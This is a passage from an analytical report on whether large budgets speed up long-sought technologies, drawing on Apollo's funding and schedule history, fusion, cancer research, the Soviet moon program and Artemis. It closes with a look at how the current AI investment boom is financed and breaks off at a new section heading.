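Webb put the chance of meeting a target set so far ahead at "no better than fifty-fifty," even for the late-1967 plan, but he thought the odds of landing by the end of the decade were excellent. He said NASA chose a difficult date on purpose because it kept people working hard.

Landing in late 1966 would have meant moving up every major flight. The Saturn V would have had to make its first test flight in September 1965, seven months ahead of plan, and carry a crew by June 1966, a full year ahead. Webb listed what NASA would have to do:

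- start heavy work on the spacecraft's and rocket's subsystems very early, with no room for a serious failure in testing or flight
- test all the rocket's stages in parallel and develop the first stage faster
- develop alternative versions of some components in case the first choice failed
- use far more overtime and double or triple shifts
- have contractors hire large numbers of people quickly

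Each of these measures costs more for every month it saves. For instance, a backup component is wasted if the original works, and tired or newly hired workers make more mistakes. The first measure also increases the risk of delay, since an aggressive schedule sets aside no time for fixing problems. Webb stressed that the late-1966 estimate was preliminary and that NASA had studied it in much less detail than the existing plan.

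### Kennedy's meeting of November 21

Kennedy called Webb, Holmes, Seamans, Dryden, Bell and others to the White House on November 21 and secretly recorded most of the discussion. Day's *Transcript of Presidential Meeting in the Cabinet Room of the White House* shows NASA's top officials disagreeing about what the money would buy.

Holmes's charts put the first landing in October 1967 without the supplemental and in May 1967 with it. "We're money-limited right now on things we should be doing," he said. Kennedy asked Webb whether he agreed that $440 million would save six months. Webb said the money would provide some insurance against delay, but he doubted that it would save much time on the landing itself. Seamans said NASA could schedule the landing six months earlier but could not guarantee the date. He added that if a crash program ran into trouble, the problems could take longer to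 sort out than in a better-paced one.

Dryden cited Project Mercury as a warning. NASA had expected it to take 18 to 24 months, but it took 39, partly because a structural problem in the Atlas rocket delayed it by six to eight months. He said that nearly every NASA program had cost two to three times its first estimate. Seamans said he would be surprised if the lunar program's cost rose by more than 60%. Webb told Kennedy the program would cost less than $20 billion, but NASA had spent more than that on Apollo alone before the first landing.

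The timing was also a problem, because almost five months of the fiscal year had passed and Congress probably could not approve a supplemental appropriation before March or April. To gain the six months, NASA would have had to start spending at the higher rate immediately, which required Kennedy to declare that national security was at stake. If Congress then refused the money, Webb said, the program would suffer "a terrific dislocation."

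Kennedy said it would be very serious if the United States finished six months behind the Soviet Union because it hadn't given the landing priority. He told Webb that the moon landing should be NASA's top priority because he was "not that interested in space" for its own sake. Webb argued for a broader goal of American leadership in space, partly because the landing depended on scientific work outside Apollo. The meeting ended without a decision on the money.

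Kennedy asked again in December. Jerome Wiesner, his science adviser, replied on January 10, 1963, with a more selective proposal. The request had come down to $327 million, and Wiesner thought the $104 million for the Saturn V mattered most. That money could bring the rocket's first flight forward by about five months. He conceded that an earlier rocket would not necessarily mean an earlier landing, but said NASA could never regain time it lost on the rocket. Kennedy did not add the money or order a faster schedule.

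### How the landing slipped to 1969

The expected date moved several times over the next four years.

| When | Who made the estimate | Expected first landing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| November 1962 | Holmes, without extra money | October 1967 |
| September 1963 | Disher and Tischler, two NASA engineers | Late 1971 |
| November 1963 | Budget Bureau draft, using NASA's schedule | Late 1968 |
| End of 1966 | Apollo's managers in Washington | Second half of 1969 |
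| | Actual landing | July 1969 |

The landing came 21 months after Holmes's October 1967 date. NASA's schedule had already slipped by about a year when the Budget Bureau wrote its draft, partly for lack of money. Webb wanted $6.2 billion for the agency in fiscal 1964, Kennedy asked Congress for about $5.7 billion, and Congress approved $5.1 billion. According to the Budget Bureau's tentative figures, about $3.9 billion of that was for the lunar program. NASA's plan had called for $4.6 billion, and Bell's late-1968 option for $3.7 billion. NASA therefore had close to the budget for a late-1968 landing, and its target was also late 1968. If each dollar of the cut delayed the landing equally, Bell's options imply that the cut delayed it by about nine months.

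The cut also made NASA's leaders less confident. In the spring of 1964, Webb would no longer assure Congress of a landing by the end of the decade and said only that one was possible if everything went well, according to David Compton's *Where No Man Has Gone Before*.

Nine months may overstate the cut's effect, because the 1962 schedule was already unrealistic. Holmes resigned in June 1963 after further conflict with Webb, and his successor, George Mueller, asked John Disher and Del Tischler to review the program. They concluded that late 1971 was the earliest landing date in which they could have about 50% confidence under the budgets NASA expected. They also made the strongest case for more money, estimating that an extra $1.8 billion to $2.9 billion over fiscal 1965 through 1967 could bring the landing forward by one to two years and lower the program's total cost.

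NASA never got an increase of that size. The review assumed a limit of $3 billion a year for research and development from 1966, and that money also had to cover other human spaceflight work. NASA's direct spending on Apollo in 1966 was $2.94 billion. Yet the landing came more than two years before late 1971, which suggests the two engineers were too pessimistic or NASA found another way to save time.

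Mueller found a way to save time in testing the Saturn V. NASA had planned to test the rocket one stage at a time, with six flights before anyone rode on it. He introduced "all-up" testing, in which the first flight would use every stage, fully fueled, with a complete spacecraft on top. In *Revised Manned Space Flight Schedule*, Mueller (1963) officially scheduled the first crewed Saturn V flight for April 1968, on the seventh rocket, but allowed for an earlier one if two test flights succeeded. NASA put a crew on the third. Wernher von Braun, whose rocket team had been skeptical, later said that without all-up testing, the landing could not have happened as early as 1969.

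A change of method thus probably saved more time than Holmes had hoped to buy with $400 million. This was risky, because the cause of a failure on an early flight would have been harder to find. The first Saturn V flew successfully on November 9, 1967, still 20 months behind the 1962 plan.

Most of the later delay came from technical trouble. According to NASA's *Phillips Report*, Apollo program director Samuel Phillips reviewed North American Aviation's work in late 1965 to find out why the spacecraft and the Saturn V's second stage were behind schedule and over budget. He told the company's president that he could find no "substantial basis for confidence in future performance." Grumman's lunar module was also late and too heavy. Logsdon writes that by the end of 1966, Apollo's managers were saying publicly that a landing attempt before the second half of 1969 would be difficult.

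A fire killed three astronauts a few weeks later, on January 27, 1967, and delayed the first crewed flight by about 20 months, from February 1967 to October 1968. Day says the fire set back the overall schedule by more than a year and that the landing target before it was late 1968. But the landing happened about when the managers had predicted before the fire, so the fire probably delayed it by much less than 20 months. Grumman kept working on the lunar module while North American redesigned the command module, and the delays to the two spacecraft overlapped.

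By the middle of 1967, NASA had also spent about as much as Bell had expected a crash program to cost. Its obligations for fiscal 1963 through 1967 came to $15.1 billion for Apollo alone, or about $17 billion with Gemini and the robotic probes. Bell's estimate for the crash program was $16.9 billion over the same years. The main difference was that all of Bell's plans had spending falling steeply by 1967, whereas actual spending peaked in 1966 and was still close to the peak a year later, two years before the landing.

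### Whether $400 million would have helped

Apollo could not land on the moon until its slowest part, the lunar module, was ready. Day writes that no module capable of landing on the moon was available until the summer of 1969. He thinks more money would not have changed this, because Grumman's designers had to solve basic technical problems and were not short of people. If he is right, the extra money for the Saturn V in 1963 would have produced a rocket before its lander was ready.

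His view is plausible but goes somewhat further than the evidence. NASA chose Grumman only in November 1962, after months of argument with Wiesner over the best way to reach the moon, and more money would not have settled that argument. But Apollo Explorer reports that funding for the lunar module was uncertain that winter, and that the Houston center needed to know when the money would arrive. Earlier and more reliable funding might have let Grumman discover some of its problems sooner. It's possible that the landing could have happened a few months earlier, but a landing in May 1967 is very hard to believe.

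The evidence that too little money delayed Apollo is stronger than the evidence that extra money would have sped it up. After Congress cut the 1964 budget, the target date moved back by about as much as Bell's figures implied. But nobody at Kennedy's meeting would promise that more money would bring the landing forward. NASA was in a good position to judge, because it had chosen its route to the moon and hired the main contractors, and Holmes could name the rockets and spacecraft he would spend the money on.

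## Does heavy funding bring other long-sought technologies on time?

Heavy funding has sometimes brought long-sought technologies on time. It has worked better when engineers already knew roughly what to build than when nobody yet knew how to solve the problem. However, this evidence comes from a handful of famous programs, which may not be representative.

### The selection problem

People remember Apollo because it succeeded. Suppose governments had paid for ten efforts as expensive as Apollo, and only two had worked. If speeches and histories mention mainly those two, their audience will think such efforts usually succeed. A fair count would include the failures, as well as the successes that cost very little.

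In early aviation, a well-funded project failed and one with far less money succeeded. Samuel Langley, who ran the Smithsonian Institution, spent about $70,000, most of it from the US War Department, on a piloted airplane that fell into the Potomac River on December 8, 1903. The Wright brothers flew nine days later, after spending about $1,000 of their own money.

It is also hard to tell whether funding causes success, because sponsors tend to add money to programs that are going well and cut those that have stalled. Budgets and results could rise and fall together even if money made no difference. Fusion, cancer research and the other moon programs are, like Apollo, famous cases rather than a random sample. They can't be used to estimate a success rate, but they do show how expensive programs miss their deadlines.

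### The Manhattan Project, Apollo and energy research

In 2009 the Congressional Research Service compared the Manhattan Project and Apollo with the energy research that the US government funded after the 1973 oil embargo. Some members of Congress wanted to repeat the success of the first two. That June the House voted 256 to 172 against a "New Manhattan Project for Energy Independence" whose goals included a working fusion reactor.

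| Program | Total (2008 $bn) | Average year (2008 $bn) | Peak share of federal outlays | Peak share of GDP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manhattan Project, 1942–1946 | 22 | 4 | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| Apollo, 1960–1973 | 98 | 7 | 2.2% | 0.4% |
| Energy research, 1974–2008 | 118 | 3 | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Energy research, 1975–1980 only | 40 | 7 | 0.5% | 0.1% |

Apollo cost about $130 billion, more than the total for energy research. In the service's figures, energy research cost the most because the total for Apollo is too low. The service also notes that people have generally viewed energy research as less successful, though that view needs qualifying.

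The service also did not measure what the energy research achieved. In 2001 a National Research Council committee estimated that federal research on energy efficiency had cost about $7 billion and produced about $30 billion in economic benefits, much of it from better refrigerators, windows and lighting. Gains like these are easy to overlook because they come gradually.

The service gives three reasons for the different outcomes. The Manhattan Project and Apollo each had one clear goal, whereas energy research was supposed to produce energy that was clean, affordable and reliable at once. A military rival threatened the country in the first two cases, while the energy threat was mostly economic. The government was the customer for the bomb and the moon rocket, but energy technology had to sell on the open market.

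This explanation is plausible but hard to separate from the effect of funding. Energy research in the late 1970s received as much per year as Apollo's average in the Congressional Research Service's table, but the government divided the money among many technologies. According to the service's *Renewable Energy R&D Funding History* (2018), nuclear power received 37% of the money from 1978 to 2018, fossil fuels 24%, renewable energy 18% and energy efficiency 16%. Even nuclear power, which includes fission and fusion, averaged only about $1.4 billion a year in 2016 dollars, roughly a seventh of Apollo's average. Programs with several goals usually have less money for each, so it is impossible to tell whether the number of goals or the lack of money did more harm.

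The Manhattan Project also shows what almost unlimited money can do. The first cost estimate was $148 million for 1942 to 1944, but the project cost $2.2 billion through 1946, about 15 times as much. Its managers didn't know whether enriching uranium or making plutonium would work better, so they built enormous plants for both, while a program with a fixed budget would have had to choose one.

### Fusion: a plan with prices and dates

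Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, as happens in the sun. A power plant would have to keep its fuel at around 100 million degrees, and many designs use magnets to hold the fuel in a ring-shaped machine called a tokamak. The US Energy Research and Development Administration's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976) set out five levels of effort and estimated when each would lead to a demonstration power plant.

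| Level of effort | Demonstration plant | Total cost from 1978 (1978 $bn) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| I. Steady research | Possibly never | – |
| II. Moderately expanding | 2005 | 16.2 |
| III. Aggressive | 1998 | 15.5 |
| IV. Accelerated | 1993 | 14.8 |
| V. Maximum effective effort | About 1990 | 20.1 |

Up to a point, a faster schedule would have lowered the program's total cost, mainly because there would have been fewer years of operating costs. Shortening the schedule by the last three years would have raised the total by 36%. Kennedy's officials had found a similar pattern in 1962 when they compared dates for the moon landing.

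ERDA's planners wrote that experimental results could move these dates substantially, and that a single decision to wait for more evidence in 1979 could delay the 1998 plant until 2004. They were also extrapolating a long way, because a reactor needed temperatures several times higher than existing machines had reached, and theory predicted that the fuel would start to lose heat differently as it got hotter.

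Congress never fully funded the plan. The Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory's table of actual budgets, *OFES and DP Budgets for Fusion, 1953-2002*, implies that magnetic fusion received about $4.6 billion in 1978 dollars from 1978 through 1998, or 30% of what the aggressive plan required. The shortfall was about a fifth in 1978, but in 1995 the program received $166 million of the $1.04 billion the plan called for.

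In 1980 Congress passed a law calling for a 20-year, $20 billion effort to build a demonstration fusion plant by about 2000. The energy crisis was ending when President Carter signed it. Stephen Dean, who had chaired the committee behind the 1976 plan, says the government never carried out the law (Dean (2004), in *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program*). The Department of Energy's 1985 plan moved away from the goal of a reactor by 2000, partly because there was "less urgency" (Department of Energy (1985)).

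Rowberg (2000) reviewed four decades of committee reports for *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program* and found that members of Congress kept praising the goal of fusion energy while cutting the program's funding. For fiscal 1996, Congress gave the program 40% less than it had requested and about a third less than the year before. By then the Department of Energy was aiming for a demonstration plant around 2025 and a commercial one around 2040, and it warned that tight budgets might delay both.

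No fusion power plant was running in 2026. Only one machine had produced net energy from fusion, according to *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy* (Shankland, 2026), a blog post for Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which expects its own tokamak to be next. That machine, the National Ignition Facility, is a laser laboratory in California. In December 2022, fusion in a fuel pellet there released more energy than the lasers had delivered to the target, but running the lasers took about a hundred times as much electricity as the fusion released.

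Private investors have since become a major source of money. Commonwealth raised $1 billion in August 2026, after $863 million the year before and $1.8 billion in 2021 (World Nuclear News' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion* (2026)). Another company, Helion, plans to supply Microsoft with electricity by 2028, a date that TechSpot's *Fusion startups keep promising power plants, the physics still says otherwise* (2026) treats skeptically.

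### Cancer: a larger budget and an unknown mechanism

In January 1971, President Nixon said the "concentrated effort that split the atom and took man to the moon" should be turned against cancer. He signed the National Cancer Act that December. The National Cancer Institute's budget more than tripled, from about $233 million in 1971 to about $760 million in 1976. Some supporters had hoped for a cure by that year.

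Researchers found no general cure. The age-adjusted US death rate from cancer kept rising until 1991. It has since fallen by about a third, partly because fewer people smoke, and the share of patients who live at least five years after diagnosis has risen from about half in the mid-1970s to about 70%. These are large gains, but they came decades after the hoped-for date, and the institute alone spent well over $100 billion. *Are Moonshots Giant Leaps of Faith?*, in Issues in Science and Technology, points out that President Obama's 2016 initiative to end cancer resembled Nixon's in many respects.

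The main obstacle was that scientists did not know how cancer works. Biologists first showed in 1976 that normal cells carry genes that can turn them cancerous, and they identified the first mutation in such a gene in a human tumor in 1982. The biologist Sol Spiegelman had warned that an all-out effort against cancer would be like trying to land on the moon without knowing Newton's laws of gravity.

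Money did eventually help by paying for some of the basic biology behind later drugs. One of the best known, imatinib, turned a form of leukemia from a usually fatal disease into one that most patients can live with for many years. It reached the market in 2001, a date nobody could have planned in 1971.

### The Soviet moon program

The Soviet Union had a clear goal, a powerful rival and a government customer, yet it never landed anyone on the moon. Its leaders did not formally approve a landing until August 1964, more than three years after Kennedy's speech. They also divided the work between rival design bureaus, giving Sergei Korolev's the landing and Vladimir Chelomei's a separate mission to fly cosmonauts around the moon.

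Korolev and Valentin Glushko, the country's leading builder of rocket engines, could not agree on which fuel to use. Korolev turned to Nikolai Kuznetsov, whose bureau made aircraft engines and had little experience with rockets. Kuznetsov's engines were fairly small, so the first stage of Korolev's N1 rocket needed 30 of them. To save time and money, the program did not build a stand to test the whole stage on the ground. The N1 flew four times between 1969 and 1972 and failed every time. The second failure destroyed the launch pad 17 days before Apollo 11 landed.

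Historians usually put the cost of the Soviet Moon program at about 3.6 billion rubles by the start of 1973. That was about $4 billion at the official exchange rate of the 1960s, but the Soviet government set that rate, so the dollar figure is a poor measure of the real resources involved. The program was certainly short of money, but a bigger budget might not have been enough. It could have paid for a test stand, but it could not have made Korolev and Glushko work together. NASA had quarrels too, but it could overrule its contractors. An essay in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, calls Apollo "a triumph of management as much as engineering."

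### Artemis

NASA's Artemis program aims to land people on the Moon, which the agency has done before. Dreier expects the program to cost about $105 billion in 2025 dollars between 2017 and a first landing in 2028, compared with about $290 billion for Apollo up to its first landing. The Artemis figure excludes earlier work on its rocket and crew capsule, which NASA began in 2011 and 2006 respectively, so the program's full cost is higher.

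The Artemis landing date has moved repeatedly. NASA was planning for 2028 when Vice President Mike Pence told the agency in March 2019 to land by 2024. Congress didn't pay for the faster schedule. For fiscal 2021, NASA requested about $3.3 billion for a lander and got $850 million. It didn't hire SpaceX to build one until April 2021. The target later slipped to 2027. In February 2026, after problems had delayed the previous mission, NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, announced that the agency wouldn't land in 2027 either (Scientific American's *NASA scraps 2027 Artemis III moon landing in favor of 2028 mission*).

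Artemis III will instead test docking with a lander in Earth orbit in 2027, though NASA had set no firm launch date when *NASA lays out plan for Artemis 3 moon-lander test flight* (Wall, 2026) reported on the mission in October. NASA still hopes to land on the moon in 2028. It will choose between landers from SpaceX and Blue Origin after tests show which is better, according to *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* (CBS News, 2026). NASA lost about one in five of its employees in 2025, leaving about 14,000.

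### What kinds of problems suit a moonshot?

In his 1977 book *The Moon and the Ghetto*, the economist Richard Nelson asked why a country that could send people to the moon had made so little progress against poverty in its cities. *Can a Moonshot Fix Poverty After All?*, an Issues in Science and Technology review of a more recent book, lays out the argument that Apollo had advantages that efforts against poverty lack. Apollo's engineers could build on powerful existing technology, the people involved largely agreed on what they wanted and could easily tell what worked, and the public had to do little except pay.

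Nelson (2011), in *The Moon and the Ghetto revisited*, applied the question to other fields. He writes that doctors can now prevent or cure many diseases that used to kill people, while methods of educating children have barely improved.

The economist Mariana Mazzucato, whose book the reviewer was discussing, is more optimistic. She thinks governments can direct whole economies toward social goals much as NASA directed its contractors. The reviewer objects that she doesn't explain in detail how governments would overcome the differences Nelson identified.

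Mohsin (2026) complains in *The Science of Moonshots*, an essay for the Federation of American Scientists, that "moonshot" has become a marketing term. According to a summary in the Good Science Project's *Moonshots, the Impact of Science Cuts, the Genesis Mission, and more*, Mohsin would reserve the word for programs with a distinct structure and objective.

The history of fusion suggests that a measurable goal is not enough. Physicists have agreed for decades to test whether a machine releases more energy than went into heating its fuel, but they needed most of a century to pass that test. It seems to matter more whether the science is already understood, which officials can sometimes judge in advance. NASA's planners reported before Kennedy's speech that a moon landing needed no breakthroughs, while cancer researchers could not have said that about their own goal in 1971.

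The Manhattan Project is a partial exception. President Roosevelt tentatively approved work on a bomb in January 1942, eleven months before physicists in Chicago produced the first controlled nuclear chain reaction. Heavy funding can therefore pay off even when it begins shortly before the central idea has been demonstrated. It helped that physicists had good theoretical reasons to expect the reaction to work and could test it within a year.

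### Were the failures just underfunded?

Supporters of fusion reply that nobody ever tried spending heavily on it. Steven Cowley, a British physicist, told *The New Yorker* that US spending had been close to "the maximum amount you could spend in order to never get there" (quoted in Steger 2021). Cowley meant the lowest level in the 1976 plan, about $1 billion a year in 2021 dollars, or roughly $300 million in 1978 dollars. Actual budgets stayed near that level until 1984 and then fell well below it. Dean thinks magnetic fusion would probably have achieved ignition, a reaction that keeps itself hot, by 2004 if the government had built a test reactor proposed for the early 1990s.

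This reply is stronger than most because ERDA's planners estimated the cost and the completion date beforehand, instead of saying after a failure that the program had needed more money. Congress provided less than a third of the amount they specified, so the 1976 plan cannot count as a case in which heavy funding failed.

The full budget might not have worked. In 1979 the GAO, Congress's auditor, judged that fusion was still in basic research and faced "formidable" problems of physics and engineering. The National Ignition Facility is a useful test of heavy funding because the nuclear weapons program paid for it, and by 1996 that program's fusion budget had overtaken the one for magnetic fusion. The facility cost billions of dollars, and its builders aimed to ignite a fuel pellet around 2010. But they didn't understand well enough how the fuel would behave when the lasers crushed it, and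 net energy came twelve years late.

ITER, an international tokamak under construction in France, ran into a different problem. Its seven partners, which include the United States, the European Union and China, each supply parts from their own industries. This has made the project slow to manage and hard to correct when components don't fit. The partners signed their agreement in 2006 and planned to start the machine in 2016, but they now expect to begin research in 2034.

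Underfunding explains even less of the delay in curing cancer, because the budget grew quickly in the years when supporters hoped for a cure. It explains more of the delay in Artemis, because Congress withheld most of the money for the lander, which became one of the main obstacles to an earlier landing.

### Money, knowledge, organization or demand

The cases differ in what held them back most. The table is a judgment, and some entries are open to argument.

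| Effort | Main limit | Other limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Energy research after 1973 | Demand, once oil prices fell | Money, divided among many technologies |
| Magnetic fusion in the US | Money | Knowledge; demand |
| Laser fusion | Knowledge | – |
| ITER | Organization | Money; knowledge |
| Cancer after 1971 | Knowledge | – |
| Soviet moon program | Organization | Money |
| Artemis | Money | Organization |

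More money helps most when money is the main limit. When knowledge is missing, money can pay for more experiments and parallel attempts, but nobody can predict when one will succeed. A shortage of money can also have a deeper cause, as in the US, where fusion budgets fell largely because cheaper oil made the country less interested in alternatives.

Many who expect AGI soon treat money as the main constraint. Brockman believes models will keep improving as developers add computing power. If so, developers can reach AGI by buying enough chips. Sekhon more cautiously calls the spending a scientific bet, which can fail for reasons that money cannot fix.

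Many doubters think researchers don't yet know how to build AGI. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has long argued that language models will not reach human-level intelligence at any size and that researchers need a different design. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI, expects very powerful AI but said in November 2025 that the field had returned to an age of research and that scaling up alone would not be enough. On their view, AGI is like a cure for cancer in 1971, in that a larger budget makes success more likely but doesn't make its date predictable.

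Advocates of AI investment expect AI systems to take over much of the research, so that money spent on computers would also produce the missing knowledge. Advocates of earlier programs could not make this argument. Whether it works depends partly on how much research can be done without large experiments, which still need scarce chips.

AI looks more like energy research than like Apollo by the Congressional Research Service's three criteria, because companies disagree about what AGI is and private customers have to pay for the results. Unlike a fusion program, which has no electricity to sell until it has a working reactor, AI companies already earn billions of dollars from models that fall short of their goal. That income makes them less dependent on Congress than fusion was. But investors worry about demand, and a fall in what customers will pay could cut research budgets, as cheaper oil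 did for fusion.

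## Why did political support for Apollo's budget fade, and how long can AI spending last?

Apollo's spending fell after 1966 mainly because NASA had already bought most of what it needed to reach the moon. Weak political support had a greater effect on what came after Apollo, since neither Congress nor President Nixon would pay for another program on the same scale. AI spending depends on investors who expect a profit. Analysts expect it to level off at about 3% of American GDP a year from 2027 to 2029, but they have underestimated it before. Some of the companies investing in AI now spend more cash than their businesses bring in.

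### What kept Apollo funded

Kennedy won approval for Apollo when Soviet successes in space had alarmed Congress and economists were calling for more government spending. James Webb, NASA's administrator, expected the sense of crisis to pass and tried, with little success, to commit future presidents and Congresses to paying for the program. He also raised his cost estimates so that NASA could finish Apollo even if Congress cut its budget requests, according to American Spacecraft. In 1963 he presented a projection of more than $35 billion for the agency through 1970.

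Kennedy himself worried in September 1963 that Apollo would hurt him in the 1964 election because public support was waning, the historian John Logsdon says in CBS News' *Apollo 11*. Logsdon thinks Kennedy would have continued anyway, in cooperation with the Soviet Union if possible. After the assassination, Webb sometimes asked for support by saying that a landing would be a fitting tribute to Kennedy.

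Lyndon Johnson was a more dependable ally. He came from Texas, where NASA had built its center for human spaceflight, and he had long promoted the space program. In 1964, Webb lobbied Congress for Johnson's civil rights bill as a personal favor, then used Johnson's gratitude to keep the administration's support for NASA.

Apollo's contracts also created political support. Grumman worked in New York and North American Aviation in California, and NASA had large centers in Alabama, Florida and Mississippi. Charles Schultze, Johnson's budget director from 1965 to 1968, recalled little pressure from liberals in Congress to cut the program, because many of them came from states that received its money. *Astronauts, guns, and butter*, in The Space Review, reproduces the interview in which he said this.

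### What Americans told pollsters

Apollo was less popular than people now tend to assume. *Public opinion polls and perceptions of US human spaceflight* (Launius, 2003) found that throughout the 1960s, 45% to 60% of Americans thought the government was spending too much on space. The share who thought Apollo was worth its cost exceeded half in only one poll, taken at the time of the first landing. The table combines Launius's figure for that poll with results from Gallup and from a New Atlantis review of old surveys.

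| Date | Question | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May 1961 | Should the country spend an estimated $40 billion, about $225 per person, to send a man to the moon? | 33% yes, 58% no |
| 1964 | Should Americans "go all out" to beat the Russians to the moon? | 26% yes, 66% "not too important" |
| 1965 | What are your top three priorities for the government? | 4% chose reaching the moon before Russia |
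| 1967 | Is it important to try to send a man to the moon before Russia does? | 33% yes |
| July 1969 | Was Apollo worth its cost? | 53% yes |
| April 1970 | Was the landing worth $4 billion a year for nine years? | 39% yes, 56% no |

The wording of the poll questions probably lowered support. The 1961 question gave a price 55% above Apollo's eventual cost, and the 1970 question implied a total of $36 billion, about 40% too high. The New Atlantis notes that support was twice as high when another Gallup question in May 1961 did not mention the cost. But in a July 1967 Harris poll, a plurality opposed the program even without being told the price.

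In a 1965 Harris poll, more people said the space program was worth $4 billion a year than said it was not, so Launius's claim that a majority consistently thought Apollo was not worth the cost is slightly too strong. Even in 1965, when Harris named other uses for the money, between 51% and 58% preferred each of them to space.

Unpopularity alone cannot explain the fall in spending, because Apollo's budget grew more than tenfold between 1961 and 1964 without majority support. Opinion also changed little while the budget fell. The share of Americans who wanted to cut space spending rose from a third in the summer of 1965 to 40% three and a half years later, and Apollo's yearly budget fell by 23% over roughly the same period. As early as 1962, politicians could have cut NASA's budget without angering many voters.

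Apollo became more popular in retrospect, but too late to help NASA in the 1970s. In a 2026 Ipsos poll, 62% of Americans thought the benefits of sending people into space were worth the costs, according to Edwards-Levy's *What nearly 80 years of polls say about US attitudes on space*.

### Why the budget fell after 1966

Schultze gave the simplest reason for the decline: "all the big equipment had already been ordered and built." The fiscal 1968 budget provides a check on his explanation. NASA asked Congress for $2,546.5 million for Apollo that year, and Congress cut $50.5 million, or 2%, according to *Where No Man Has Gone Before*. NASA's request was already about $390 million below Apollo's direct costs of $2.94 billion in fiscal 1966, so Congress's cut was only about a ninth of the total reduction.

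Johnson's budget officials had reviewed the request before Congress saw it, so the division is only approximate. Early in 1966, Schultze had recommended that Johnson delay the landing until the 1970s and cancel the projects planned to follow it. Johnson refused. In August 1967 Schultze tried again, writing that it would be "better to abandon this goal now" than to miss it a year later for technical reasons. Johnson kept the goal but reluctantly agreed to some cuts. Spending then fell further than Schultze had recommended, partly because the work was running late.

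The war in Vietnam put pressure on the whole budget. Schultze estimated that it was adding $20 billion to $25 billion a year to federal spending by about 1970, three to four times what the space program cost. Johnson also wanted to protect his new antipoverty programs. When he asked Congress for a tax increase in 1967, members demanded spending cuts in return, and Schultze proposed that about $350 million of the $2.5 billion in cuts come from space.

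Budget cuts affected NASA's other projects before Apollo. Physics Today's *Budgetary restraints* (1966) reported that by early 1966 the agency had canceled a solar observatory and postponed Voyager, a mission to Mars, while Apollo stayed on schedule. For fiscal 1968, Congress cut NASA's request by $517 million. It cut space science by 22%, which ended Voyager, and cut Apollo Applications, a plan to use Apollo hardware for later missions, by 31%.

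The January 1967 fire came one day after NASA presented Apollo Applications to the press. The investigation angered members of Congress because NASA had not told them about its persistent problems with North American Aviation, according to *A Robotic and Piloted Planetary Exploration Program for the 1970s* (2022). The fire and the Vietnam budget crisis affected the same year's appropriation, so nobody can say how much each contributed to the cuts. Congress made most of the cuts to programs unrelated to the fire and left Apollo almost untouched.

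Politics affected Apollo itself more after the first landing. NASA canceled Apollo 20 in early 1970 because of limited funding, and canceled two more missions that September after further cuts, including $50 million from Apollo. Apollo Explorer attributes much of the drop in Apollo's funding at that time to an expected slowdown in costs, but adds that the shortage of money forced drastic changes.

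The larger political decision was to not replace Apollo. Some at NASA hoped to go on to Mars, but Americans opposed funding a Mars landing by 53% to 39% in another Gallup poll, taken in 1969. On the eve of the Apollo 11 launch, the civil rights leader Ralph Abernathy led demonstrators to Cape Canaveral behind mules that symbolized rural poverty, according to NASA's history *The Space Shuttle Decision*. Nixon's White House quickly rejected Mars as a national goal. *Lessons from the Past* (Logsdon, 2018) explains that Nixon chose to treat space as one of the government's ordinary, "day in and day out" activities, which had to compete with everything else for money.

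NASA's totals are consistent with this account. Between fiscal 1966 and 1973, the agency's annual outlays fell by $2.6 billion, while Apollo's annual obligations fell by $3.2 billion. Spending on the rest of NASA was slightly higher in 1973 than in 1966 in cash terms, although inflation had reduced what the money could buy. The agency shrank because Apollo ended and no program of similar size replaced it.

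### What pays for the AI boom

The hyperscalers' managers, not Congress, decide how much to invest, and they invest because they expect customers to pay for the capacity. Shareholders can make investing harder by selling their shares, and lenders can do so by charging more interest. At Alphabet and Meta, though, the founders hold most of the voting power, so outside shareholders cannot overrule them.

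For most of the boom, the companies could pay for data centers out of operating cash flow, the cash their businesses generate before investment. The four hyperscalers' free cash flow, which is what remains after capital expenditure, was $62 billion in the year to September 2026, down 70% from a year earlier and 59% from a quarter earlier, according to Fitzgerald. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all had negative free cash flow in the third quarter. Amazon's operations generated $42.4 billion in cash that quarter, and it spent $77.3 billion on property and equipment (Moltzen (2026), in *The $50 Billion Week and the Buildout’s Debt Challenge*).

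The cash ran down quickly because capital spending grew much faster than operating cash flow. Epoch AI found that from 2023 to early 2026, capital spending at the four companies and Oracle grew by about 70% a year, while operating cash flow grew by about 23%. At those rates, spending as a share of cash flow rises by 38% a year (1.70 ÷ 1.23 = 1.38), so a company investing half of its cash flow would be investing all of it in a little over two years. Epoch AI calculated in June that total spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. It expected Alphabet to reach that point in early 2027 and Meta in the third quarter of 2027, but both had a quarter of negative free cash flow sooner. A single quarter can be misleading, however, since Alphabet's cash flow, for instance, included payment of a European fine.

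A company can have negative free cash flow and still be profitable, because equipment costs count against profits only gradually. All five companies remain profitable, but they need money from elsewhere to keep spending more than they take in. Alphabet stopped buying back its shares, which had cost it more than $60 billion a year, and sold $50 billion of new ones in the second quarter, according to 董's *AI“资本局*, a Chinese summary of Morgan Stanley research.

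Most of the new money is borrowed. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, examined this borrowing closely for the first time in November 2026 (Lichtenberg 2026, *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*). By October, companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt tied to advanced computing, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. This debt made up about 31% of the year's bond issues by financially strong companies outside the finance industry, up from less than 6%.

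The Fed also found that seven large technology companies have made more than $3 trillion of commitments that do not appear as debt in their accounts. Over $1 trillion of this is for leases that have not started. The rest is guarantees and "take-or-pay" contracts, under which a buyer must pay for goods or capacity whether or not it uses them. The Fed warns against comparing the total directly with debt, because the total is a maximum and includes payments due many years from now.

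Accounting choices make the spending harder to track. Microsoft extended the expected life of its data centers from 15 to 25 years, which moved many leases into a category it excludes from capital expenditure. Morgan Stanley's analysts say the change makes Microsoft's spending look lower and its free cash flow look higher, although the company still has to pay the rent.

### The case that spending will continue

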